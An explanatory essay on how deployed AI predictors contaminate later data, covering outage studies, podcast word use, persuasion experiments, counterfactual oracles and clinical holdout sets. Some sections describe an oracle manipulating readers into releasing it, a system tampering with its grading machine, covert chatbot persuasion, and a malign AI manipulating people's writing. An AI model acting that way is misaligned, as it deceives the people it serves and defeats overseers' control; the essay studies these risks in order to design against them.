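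These experiments give only a lower bound on performative power, because researchers try a few alternatives out of many and see the net change in clicks, not each person's change. They can therefore show that a firm has power but can't certify that it has none, which would require an upper bound. *Performative Power* gives another example from search advertising, where the first slot drew 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second, or 21% of the second slot's rate. The firm's true power could be any amount above that. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that even the lower bound assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on how the firm treats others, which is false in the housing example.

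### What happens when the answers stop

ChatGPT outages let researchers see what changes when nobody can consult it. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines eight major outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during these outages, according to Singapore Management University, where Cheng teaches. The drop was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, when traders would most want help interpreting it.

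In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He found a similar effect among small investors. She divided trading days into five-minute intervals and compared those during outages with the rest. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, and their number of trades fell by 6.3%. The result held when she left out days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test showed no significant effect.

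The content of the trades changed too. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports research finding that small investors' trades began to follow AI readings of the news almost as soon as ChatGPT was released, and stopped following them during outages. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had followed such readings for years before that. So share prices from before ChatGPT's release, though free of its influence, were already influenced by other machine predictions.

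Everyone trades at the same market price, so these effects reach investors who have never used a chatbot. But the 6% drop in volume does not measure how wrong prices were. Cheng and colleagues found that prices moved less during outages, which is consistent with well-informed investors trading less. They also found that, over the long run, AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative about companies. A developer who wants to know what a company is worth may therefore prefer the influenced price.

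An outage resembles a withheld case, in which a developer picks a case at random and nobody sees the predictor's answer. Nobody sees new answers during an outage either, and servers usually fail for reasons unrelated to any one company. But the timing isn't truly random, because heavy demand can bring a service down, and the same event may drive both the demand and the trading. This is why He's checks on news days matter.

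The bigger problem is that the effects of earlier answers continue during an outage. An investor who bought shares on Monday because of an answer still owns them during Tuesday's outage, and Tuesday's opening price already reflects the purchase. Beliefs persist too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion produced by a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, remained a month later. An effect that fades at a steady rate to 40% of its original size in a month loses about 3% in a day and a little over 0.1% in an hour. Beliefs about shares may fade faster than political opinions, but most of the earlier influence would remain after an hour's outage.

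Outage studies therefore measure what people do without fresh answers, not what the market would look like if ChatGPT had never been deployed. The difference grows as people come to depend on the answers, because a trader who has stopped reading company reports herself can't resume at once when the service fails. The eight outages also date from 2023. Someone who loses access to one assistant today can open another, which may have learned from much the same text, so an outage now could leave trading volume almost unchanged even if AI influenced trading more than before.

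A ban interrupts use for longer than an outage does. In spring 2023, Italians lost normal access to ChatGPT for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority intervened. Under the same assumption about fading, more than 40% of an effect on opinions would have remained when the service returned. Anyone with a virtual private network could also bypass the block. Italians kept reading news and trading at prices from countries where people still used ChatGPT, so comparing Italy with its neighbours could measure only the part of the influence that did not cross the border.

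### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

One way to look for influence on people's habits is to study their language. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", far more often than people did. Counting these words in written text shows little about people, because the writer may have pasted in a chatbot's sentence. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, note that for many texts it is no longer clear whether a human wrote them. Unscripted speech avoids this problem because speakers have to come up with the words themselves.

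Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues carried out the largest such study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and later extended it to podcasts published up to April 2026. They trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous talk and used it to filter the podcasts, which left 824,634 episodes. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT neither favoured nor avoided and whose combined frequency had matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release.

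Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the control predicted (margin of error 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts and only 9% in a sample across all topics, while in sports podcasts the word became slightly rarer. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common and 8 less common. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates as pretend releases and found no comparable rise.

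They also tested the mechanism directly in an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. People can't report an influence they haven't noticed, so a developer could not find it by asking them.

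Anderson and colleagues found a weaker pattern in 22 million words from 17 podcasts. The AI-associated words became about 23% more common on average after 2022, while their ordinary synonyms barely changed. Of the 20 AI-associated words that occurred, 14 became more common, five of them significantly, but "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. They leave open whether AI caused the overall rise or whether the language was changing anyway. Yakura and colleagues have better evidence on this point because they used a control and pretend releases.

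The podcast studies also contain a small example of a predictor influencing which data are selected. To find popular programmes for their sample, Anderson and colleagues consulted Apple's and Spotify's recommendations and queried Google, YouTube and ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore helped choose the recordings they used to look for its influence. This probably did little harm to the comparison, because they took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for every podcast, but it shows how hard it is to keep a predictor out of a study, even one about that predictor.

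The later history of "delve" poses a more serious problem for certifying a record. Its use peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, ending 15% below the control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the sample across all topics. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI text, while OpenAI's newer models also used it less. Avoiding a word because it is associated with AI is also a form of influence. As the word's frequency fell, it must at some point have matched the control. A developer who compared podcasts from that time with the control would have found no difference, and might have concluded that speech had recovered from ChatGPT's influence.

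Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT could have affected all words to some degree, including the neutral words used as a control. Their comparison shows that the words ChatGPT favours rose relative to neutral ones, but it doesn't show how people would speak without chatbots. They conclude that developers can no longer treat human language as an independent anchor for training. This is close to the view that almost everything is affected, and it is persuasive as a claim about how far the influence reaches.

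A measurable effect can still be small. In Anderson and colleagues' podcasts, "delve" went from 2.9 uses per million words to 4.3, a rise of nearly half but fewer than two extra uses per million words. That would mislead a linguist studying the verb, but hardly anyone else. The worry is that opinions and ways of reasoning might spread by the same route, and we can't tell from these counts whether they do.

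### Influence without an answer

Every chain so far has started with somebody reading an answer. But in experiments from March 2026, reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) found that people may change their behaviour merely because they believe a predictor has made a prediction about them.

The 1,305 participants faced versions of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. In the main version, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing, and participants could take both boxes or only Box B. Naito and Shirado told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. Because the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always yielded $1 more than taking only Box B. In one study of 601 people, 15.3% gave up the guaranteed dollar when a random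 mechanism had filled Box B, compared with 45% when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice and 42% when they had also chatted with the AI first.

In another study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For one group the system predicted "both boxes" every time, so anyone who took only Box B found it empty. Fewer people took only Box B as the rounds went on, but 30.6% still did in the last round. Those who had done so from the start had by then seen the prediction fail four times and had earned nothing. The 30.6% was twice the 15.3% in the earlier study's random condition. However, participants in that study chose only once.

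Meanwhile, the share of correct predictions across both groups in the five-round study rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people had adapted to the system, which never changed what it predicted for anyone. A developer who looked only at the accuracy figures would have concluded that the predictor had learned.

The AI in these experiments made no real predictions, so all the influence came from people's beliefs about it. The predictor's existence was enough to influence people, as it was in the office that closed its telephone line to pay for a forecast screen. Keeping an answer secret would not remove this influence if people know it exists.

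However, the stakes were a few dollars, and the puzzle is designed to make beliefs about a predictor matter. When the researchers used everyday stories instead, such as a job interview, 26.7% of choices were equivalent to choosing Box B under an AI prediction, compared with 10.6% without any prediction. With a human expert, the figure was 36.6%. People have long adjusted their behaviour to what doctors, teachers and bank managers expect of them, so older records also contain this sort of influence. Although those records are free of one particular predictor, they do not show how people behave when nobody is predicting them.

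### Opinions

The evidence on opinions is the most mixed, and much of it goes against the view. AI can certainly persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which AI systems competed with human persuaders, including world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly, because coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

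But those systems were trying to persuade, and a predictor is meant only to answer questions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two cases. When researchers told a model to argue for one side, it had a large effect on people's opinions. When the model only gave information, they detected no effect, and the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out the smallest effect they had said in advance they would care about. A developer would need this kind of certificate, which shows that any influence is below a stated size. This one covers only the questions in that experiment and the opinions people expressed in it, not what people might think after a year of daily use.

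Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conditions closer to daily use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In the first, a chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

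The gap probably exists because few people choose to discuss economic policy with a chatbot, whereas experimenters can require participants to sit through a persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Similarly, until someone measures how often such conversations happen, a developer can infer little from laboratory effects of 20 points about how far opinions in new records have shifted.

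The 1 point measures only the extra effect of covert argument. Every group used a chatbot during the eight weeks, so any influence that ordinary chatbots have on everyone cancels out of the comparison.

How people spend real money may be harder to influence than the opinions they state. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people. Those who had a decision to make talked to ChatGPT, to another person or to nobody, then chose how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed how they divided the money. With about 140 people in each group, though, the margin of error is nearly a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. The experiment therefore could not have detected an effect as small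 as the covert chatbot's, which was 0.034 standard deviations. Its result also doesn't contradict the fundraising success that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because advising someone about a donation differs from campaigning for one.

Outside experiments, large effects on opinion are hard to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the power AI shows in studies has not appeared in real politics. The November 2026 US midterms fit his argument. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, spending to promote AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, most of it for Republicans, but the Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Two Democrats attacked in AI-made videos won their races.

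This is evidence against dramatic effects, but it can't rule out modest ones. Nobody can rerun the election without the advertisements to see whether the landslide would have been larger. Advertisements are also weak evidence about the effect of an assistant's answers, which people ask for and may trust more.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for information about elections, depending on how the question was worded. About 65% at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results. CITP also had 160 ChatGPT users ask their own accounts the same political questions with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only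 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant was in what the answers emphasised.

CITP's preliminary analysis measured the answers, not their effect on voters. But if such answers do influence people, they push Democrats one way and Republicans the other, and the two effects could cancel out in a national average.

Taken at face value, the measurements show that the influence is widespread but varies greatly in size. An agent's preference moved analysts' choices by 72 points, an outage cut share trading by about 6%, and eight weeks of covert argument shifted an opinion by about 1 point. No single adjustment could correct every record made after deployment, because the influence depends on what a developer wants to learn from the record. For example, a transcript of a 2024 science podcast is good evidence of where the guest was born but poor evidence of how often people would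 have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed.

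## The view that withholding some answers at random yields clean data

On this view, a developer can get clean data by hiding some of the predictor's answers from everyone and recording what happens in those cases. The developer has to choose the cases at random, because a hospital that hid scores only for its healthiest patients would learn little about the sicker ones.

Researchers in AI safety and medicine have worked this idea out in detail. Those in AI safety wanted to stop a powerful predictor from gaining anything by manipulating its readers, while those in medicine wanted risk scores to stay accurate after doctors begin to act on them.

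### An oracle that earns nothing when people read it

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can affect the world only through its answers. As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gives whichever answer earns the most reward, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. If the developer always switched the oracle off before anyone read its answer, it would earn no reward for manipulating people, but it would also earn none for being accurate.

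In one proposed solution, the counterfactual oracle, a random device withholds each answer with some small probability, so that no person ever sees it. An automated system stores the withheld answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If the device does not withhold the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read it.

Let F be the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months' time, and let o be the oracle's answer. I_E is 1 if the device erases the answer (event E) and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule. The reward is

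R = I_E × S(F, o)

and its expected value is the probability of erasure times the expected score given erasure:

E(R) = P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

The device ignores what the oracle wrote, so P(E) is the same for every answer and only the second factor matters. Suppose that S is minus the squared error, and write m for E(F|E), the average outcome when nobody reads the answer. Then

E[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F|E) − (m − o)²

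The variance of F given erasure doesn't depend on the oracle's answer, because nobody reads the answer. The answer affects only the last term, which is best when o = m. So the best answer is E(F|E), and the same holds for any other proper scoring rule.

The variance term caused the trouble in the earlier example of bank runs, where some forecasts made runs easier to predict. Erasure prevents the forecaster from affecting that term.

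*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) shows the same thing with a causal graph. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, which removes every arrow into the reward. When nobody reads it, the arrow from the answer to the world disappears. So the graph never has a path from the answer through the world to the reward.

The design works only if the oracle cannot tamper with the random device or the grading system. Somebody must also find out the true outcome when the answer is hidden, which restricts the questions that can be asked. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. Doctors would have to test the treatment even after an erasure, when they have no forecast to suggest that it is worth testing. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because its answer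 could influence the outcome instead.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later design that erases answers only in the world model the system uses for planning. People still get every answer, but the developer can't learn from what happens when one is withheld.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea in a small simulation. A simple neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose baseline profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the device erased the forecast, the company earned its baseline. If investors and customers saw the forecast, the company earned 0.7 times its baseline plus 0.6 times the forecast. A company with a baseline of 6 and a visible forecast of 6 would therefore earn 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

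The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its error fell to zero on those cases but not on published forecasts. This follows from the formula, under which each published forecast is too low by 0.3 times the baseline once the network has learned every baseline.

A developer could remove that error by retraining on published cases instead. In the example, the forecast would rise from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.9 and 9.5, and settle at 10.5, the solution to q = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6q. That is 1.75 times the baseline.

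| Network trained on | Forecast | Profit if nobody sees the forecast | Profit if people see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld cases | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Published cases, after many rounds | 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

Each network is accurate on the kind of case it learned from. The forecast of 10.5 comes true, but the company earns 4.5 of that only because of the forecast. The forecast of 6 is what the company would earn without a forecast, but anyone who reads it and expects a profit of 6 will be wrong. For this reason, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that it describes the wrong world. This error can be welcome in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that lead them to prevent the danger.

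The simulation illustrates the argument but hardly tests it, because its formula makes each company's profit depend only on the forecast for that company. Withheld cases are therefore clean by construction. In a real market, a published forecast for one company could move money away from another whose forecast was withheld.

Learning only from erased answers is also slow. If the device erases 1% of answers, the developer needs 100 questions for every training case. A hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year would have 200 patients whose answers were withheld, enough to estimate a readmission rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points. A predictor that answered a billion questions a day, however, would produce 10 million such cases daily.

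### Choosing training cases by lottery

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, showed that the counterfactual oracle is close to ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, training brings a system's answers closer to labels, the correct answers. Dai's version adds three requirements. The system's answer must stay hidden until the label exists. Training must continue for as long as people use the system, so that it can adapt when the world changes. The developer must also choose the training cases at random from the questions people ask.

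Dai took the random choice from Paul Christiano, who had described it in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The developer waits until the system has answered a case, then decides at random whether to train on it. If the system cannot predict that decision, it cannot answer training cases differently from the rest. Christiano concluded that a system that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others. He thought this precaution excessive for most present uses, but valued it because it took little effort and would still work for extremely capable systems.

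His conclusion applies to how the system answers, not to how accurate its answers are. The system forecasts a company's profit as 6 whether or not the developer later hides the forecast. If the forecast is hidden, it is exactly right. If it is published, it is 1.8 too low, because publication raises the profit.

Dai also listed problems that would remain even with perfectly clean labels. The system might answer badly while adapting to a change in the world. An attacker might take control of the process that supplies the labels. Training might produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy on the current case, such as accuracy on future cases. Dai had first written that a locked answer and a simple grading formula made it impossible to cheat on the grade, but later doubted this. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the grade comes from a physical machine, which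 a capable enough system might find a way to affect.

These are reasons to doubt that the predictor would be safe, but they do not show that the withheld outcomes are contaminated unless the system escapes or tampers with the labels.

### Patients without a score

Medical researchers call the patients whose scores are withheld a holdout set. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest analysis and distinguishes two risks for a patient with recorded characteristics x. The chance of a bad outcome is f(x) when doctors have no score and g(x) when they use one. A score is supposed to estimate f, but once every doctor uses it, the hospital records only outcomes that follow g.

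Refitting the score to those records without allowing for this is called naive updating. An example based on one of theirs shows the harm it can do. Take 100 similar patients who each have a 50% risk if untreated and a 10% risk if treated. Before doctors have the score, they treat none of these patients. Afterwards, each patient's chance of being treated equals their score, so the risk becomes 0.5 − 0.4 × score. Each refit sets the next score to the latest observed rate.

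| Score in use | Patients treated | Patients with the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 30 |
| 30% | 30 | 38 |
| 38% | 38 | 34.8 |
| 34.8% | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| after many refits: 35.7% | 35.7 | 35.7 |

The score settles near 36%, where it matches the records exactly but understates the untreated risk by 14 points. Using the original score prevented 20 of the 50 bad outcomes. After naive updating, nearly 6 of those 20 are no longer prevented.

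With a holdout set, the hospital would withhold the score for a few of these patients, chosen at random, and fit the next score to their data alone. Half of them would have the bad outcome, so the score would stay at 50%.

The paper's main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. A score called ASPRE estimates a woman's risk early in pregnancy, partly from ultrasound scans, and doctors offer aspirin to those at high risk. Aspirin cuts the risk by about 37%, but it carries a slight risk itself, so doctors do not give it to everyone. The score needs updating as the population changes, and a naive update would make the women who most need aspirin look safer than they are. Women in the holdout set would get no score at their first scan, and doctors would treat them according to the best practice available without one.

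### How many patients to withhold

A larger holdout set makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost of withholding n patients out of N as

cost(n) = k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was fitted to n withheld patients. The first term grows with n. In the second, k₂(n) falls, quickly at first and then more slowly, so the total has a minimum somewhere in between.

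The pre-eclampsia example assumes a population of 5 million with about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, after which the hospitals would update the score. Two estimation methods put the best size for the holdout set at 10,271 and 13,313 women, or roughly 3% of pregnancies. These sizes gave almost the same number of expected cases, 8,172 and 8,164, so an error of a few thousand in the size would do little harm. The paper advises erring on the large side, because harm can rise much faster when the holdout set is too small.

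These figures are only illustrative. The researchers did not have the original ASPRE data and simulated a substitute. Their formula also multiplies the risk of treated women by 0.37, the share that aspirin removes, when it should multiply by the 0.63 that remains. The error affects the expected number of cases more than it affects the best holdout size.

They also proved a general result about what happens as the population grows. Suppose that N patients arrive each year, that the hospital withholds n of them for each update, and that δ is the time between updates in years. Leaving out constants, there are three yearly costs:

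- n/δ for the patients who go without a score
- N/n for errors that come from fitting the score to only n patients
- Nδ for the score going out of date between updates

If n is N^(1/3) and δ is 1/N^(1/3), each of the three equals N^(2/3). With a million patients a year, the hospital would update 100 times a year and withhold predictions for 100 patients each time, or 1% of all patients. With a billion, it would update 1,000 times and withhold predictions for 1,000 patients each time, or 0.1%. The total loss grows only a hundredfold when the number of patients grows a thousandfold. But with naive updating, no updating, or any other method that leaves a lasting error, the loss grows at least in proportion to N.

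This seems to favour a predictor with a billion users over one hospital's score, but the proof assumes that risks drift steadily and without jumps, that patients are independent, that the score's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that the harm from a bad score is proportional to its squared error. The result also requires updates to become more frequent as N grows. If the hospital updates only once a year, the total harm from an outdated score grows in proportion to N, however many patients' scores it withholds. The proof also assumes that outcomes are known at once, but doctors may wait months to learn whether a pregnant woman develops pre-eclampsia, even if the score is updated every nine hours.

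### Why the hospital has to choose beforehand

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain why searching the records afterwards for patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace withholding scores. One reason is that f is the risk under ordinary care, which includes some treatment. Some women without a score would still get aspirin because their doctor was worried about them, so a group in which nobody took aspirin doesn't reflect the care that any hospital provides.

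A more serious reason is that doctors know things the records leave out. The 100 patients with a 50% untreated risk might include 50 frail patients with a risk of 80% and 50 robust patients with a risk of 20%. Doctors can see frailty, but the records do not mention it. Prompted by the score, doctors treat 40 of the frail patients and 10 of the robust ones. That leaves 10 frail and 40 robust patients untreated, and 8 in each group have the bad outcome. The rate among the untreated is therefore 16 in 50, or 32%, although it would have been 50% if doctors had treated nobody. A hospital that refitted its score to untreated patients would make much the same mistake as with a naive update.

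Collecting more records of this kind would not help, because the patients are not missing at random. If doctors treat everyone above a certain score, the records will include no untreated high-risk patients. A developer can partly correct for this if doctors' decisions are somewhat random at every level of risk, but the method works well only if those decisions are very random.

A lottery held beforehand avoids these problems because its selection doesn't depend on frailty or anything else the doctor knows. Occasionally, a lottery may be unnecessary. If some doctors never adopted the score, their patients could serve as a holdout set, provided that both the patients and the doctors are otherwise typical. That is a strong assumption, since doctors who refused a tool their colleagues accepted may differ from them in other ways.

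Even when scores are properly withheld at random, doctors can still learn how the score behaves and apply what they learn to patients whose scores are withheld. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having some doctors treat only those patients, which limits this spillover within a hospital.

### Accurate scores that harm patients

Patients whose scores are withheld also help show whether using a score does any good, which its accuracy cannot show. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and reserves the treatment for those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose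 the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40 of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months, and without it only 20 do. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive with or without it. The model learned from old records from when every patient got radiotherapy.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
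|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Accuracy of the ranking (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC is a common measure of how well a score ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because 20 more patients died, and those patients already had poor scores. A hospital that monitored only AUC would think the model had improved.

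Conversely, when extra care works, as in the earlier readmission example, AUC falls, and a hospital might withdraw a score that was saving lives.

Calibration, a different measure of accuracy, compares predicted rates with actual ones. In the example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do, so checking calibration would at least reveal that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a score is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Their proof covers only a simple situation, with a single yes-or-no characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, but it suggests that a useful score should become badly calibrated once deployed. The hospital still has to find out whether the score or some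 unrelated change caused the poor calibration.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns which doctors or other caregivers can use the score. In the radiotherapy example, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive if their doctors could not use the score, and 20% would survive if their doctors could. Because the two groups are treated over the same period, a new drug or a bad winter would affect both.

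### The ethics of withholding

The obvious objection to holdout sets is that a hospital would deliberately withhold useful information from some of its patients. In an ordinary drug trial, doctors can justify assigning treatments at random because they do not yet know which is better, a state called equipoise. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that this defence is rarely available for holdout sets. There is no equipoise when the score is known to help, and the hospital has no reason to use a score that does not help.

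Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse. A holdout set confines the harm to the patients in it, whereas a score that is never updated, or updated naively, becomes inaccurate for everyone. In the earlier example, withholding the score from 3 patients in 100 would lead to 30.6 bad outcomes on average, compared with 35.7 after naive updating. The three patients without scores would together have an extra 0.6 bad outcomes, but the whole group would have about five fewer than after naive updating. Keeping the original score would lead to slightly fewer still, 30, but only until the patients' risks changed.

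This is a strong argument for a health service choosing a policy, but a weaker one for the doctor of a withheld patient, who has a duty to that patient and not to patients on average. Chislett and colleagues accept that better outcomes overall may not be enough to justify withholding, particularly without consent. But if consent is required, the score will be fitted to volunteers, who differ from other patients, and it may be wrong for everyone else. Withholding the score from whole hospitals or districts, chosen by lottery, would at least let each doctor treat all patients alike, but it would also make the quality of care depend on where people live.

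Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a holdout set is ethical depends on the score. They consider one defensible for SPARRA but a gross violation of research ethics for the Epic Sepsis Model, even with consent. SPARRA estimates the risk that a person in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors receive it monthly as one consideration among many, so withholding it would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff who may have only minutes to act.

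Unfortunately, hospitals have the most trouble getting clean data for the scores where they need it most, because withholding a score and using an inaccurate one are most dangerous in the same settings. Staff also act on a sepsis alert at once, which distorts the records more than a family doctor's follow-up call would.

Outside medicine, withholding a prediction often does almost no harm. Chislett and colleagues mention a social media platform that predicts whether someone will click on an advertisement. A general assistant receives some questions that can safely go unanswered, such as when a film was released, and others that are urgent, such as what to do when a child has swallowed bleach. Its developer could exempt urgent questions from random withholding, but would then have no clean data about them, and the records of ordinary questions would be a poor substitute.

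### What hospitals do now

Hospitals seem to make little use of holdout sets for updating scores. Chislett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the practice was not yet standard. They cite one related trial in Wales, where researchers randomly chose when each family practice would start using a score for emergency admissions. Practices still waiting for the score served as the comparison, so nobody had to give up a score they already used. The trial measured the effect of introducing the score and was not a way of updating it. Such a comparison also ends once every practice has the score.

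*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use, from studies published between 2010 and the start of 2024. Developers had updated only seven of them. The only update methods it names are recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match observed rates, and deletion, a simple revision of the model. Recalibrating a score on patients whose doctors have already acted on it, without allowing for the treatment, is a naive update. Most of the 56 models avoided that mistake only because nobody had updated them.

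## The view that only records from before deployment can be trusted

A developer may also leave a model alone as a deliberate policy. On the most cautious view, a developer should train only on records made before anyone could read the predictor's answers. A cause cannot come after its effect, so a verified date before deployment is enough to show that no answer altered a record's content. The developer doesn't have to hold a lottery or leave any patients without scores. The date is sufficient proof however many people use the predictor and however far its effects spread, so hospitals and developers of assistants can both rely on it.

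Using only records from before a predictor's deployment rules out that predictor's influence, but not the influence of other predictors. A hospital's records from before its readmission score may date from years when doctors already used a mortality score. An assistant usually replaces an earlier version that gave similar answers to the same people, so its developer would need records from before the first version, and probably from before competitors' assistants too. For most text, that means before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

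### Proposals to train on the past

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss a powerful model that people use by asking what a document, such as a paper that solves a hard research problem, would contain under given conditions. They fear that the model might predict that a dangerous AI is the most likely author of such a paper and imitate that AI, and that it might choose self-fulfilling predictions.

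A model trained only on data from before powerful AI existed would have less basis for predicting an AI author. Asking only about the past would prevent predictions from influencing their own outcomes, because a prediction made now cannot change what happened in 2015. But the developer would give up recent data and many of the most useful questions. As a compromise, Hubinger and colleagues consider training on everything but asking about a past that went differently, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. Text from 2022 shows that no such war happened, so a model trained on it might treat the question as fiction, or as a sign that a deceptive AI had tampered with the evidence.

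They also point out that records from before deployment contain no cases in which the model's own answers changed an outcome, or could have but did not. Training on these records therefore does not teach the model whether to take its influence into account or ignore it.

Their other proposal keeps new data but removes everything an AI wrote, in the hope that the model learns never to predict AI output even though it knows that AIs exist. A single AI-written page left in the data would contradict that lesson, and nobody knows how to control what a model infers about how its developers collected its data. A malign AI could also manipulate people into writing what it wants, a difficulty that Hubinger and colleagues call perhaps fatal. An AI can influence what people write even without malice. The analysts in Anthropic's trial repeated their agent's arguments in their own reports, and a filter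 for AI authorship would keep any report that an analyst had typed.

### Models that stop at a date

Researchers have since built language models from text that ends, or nearly ends, at a chosen date. Historians want models without hindsight, and economists want to test how well a model forecasts past events when it has not read the outcomes. The AI researcher Owain Evans calls such models "vintage" in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models* and notes that the date could be as recent as 2019. This work shows how well anyone can enforce a cutoff date, although the researchers were not trying to escape a predictor's influence.

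Some researchers train models from scratch on old text because a model cannot exclude what it learned from later text. *The Memorization Problem* (2025) reports that models told to respect a historical cut-off still recalled later economic figures. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) calls training on old text alone an expensive, brute-force solution. That is true of large models, but small ones can be cheap to train. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three on old Polish text for about $104.

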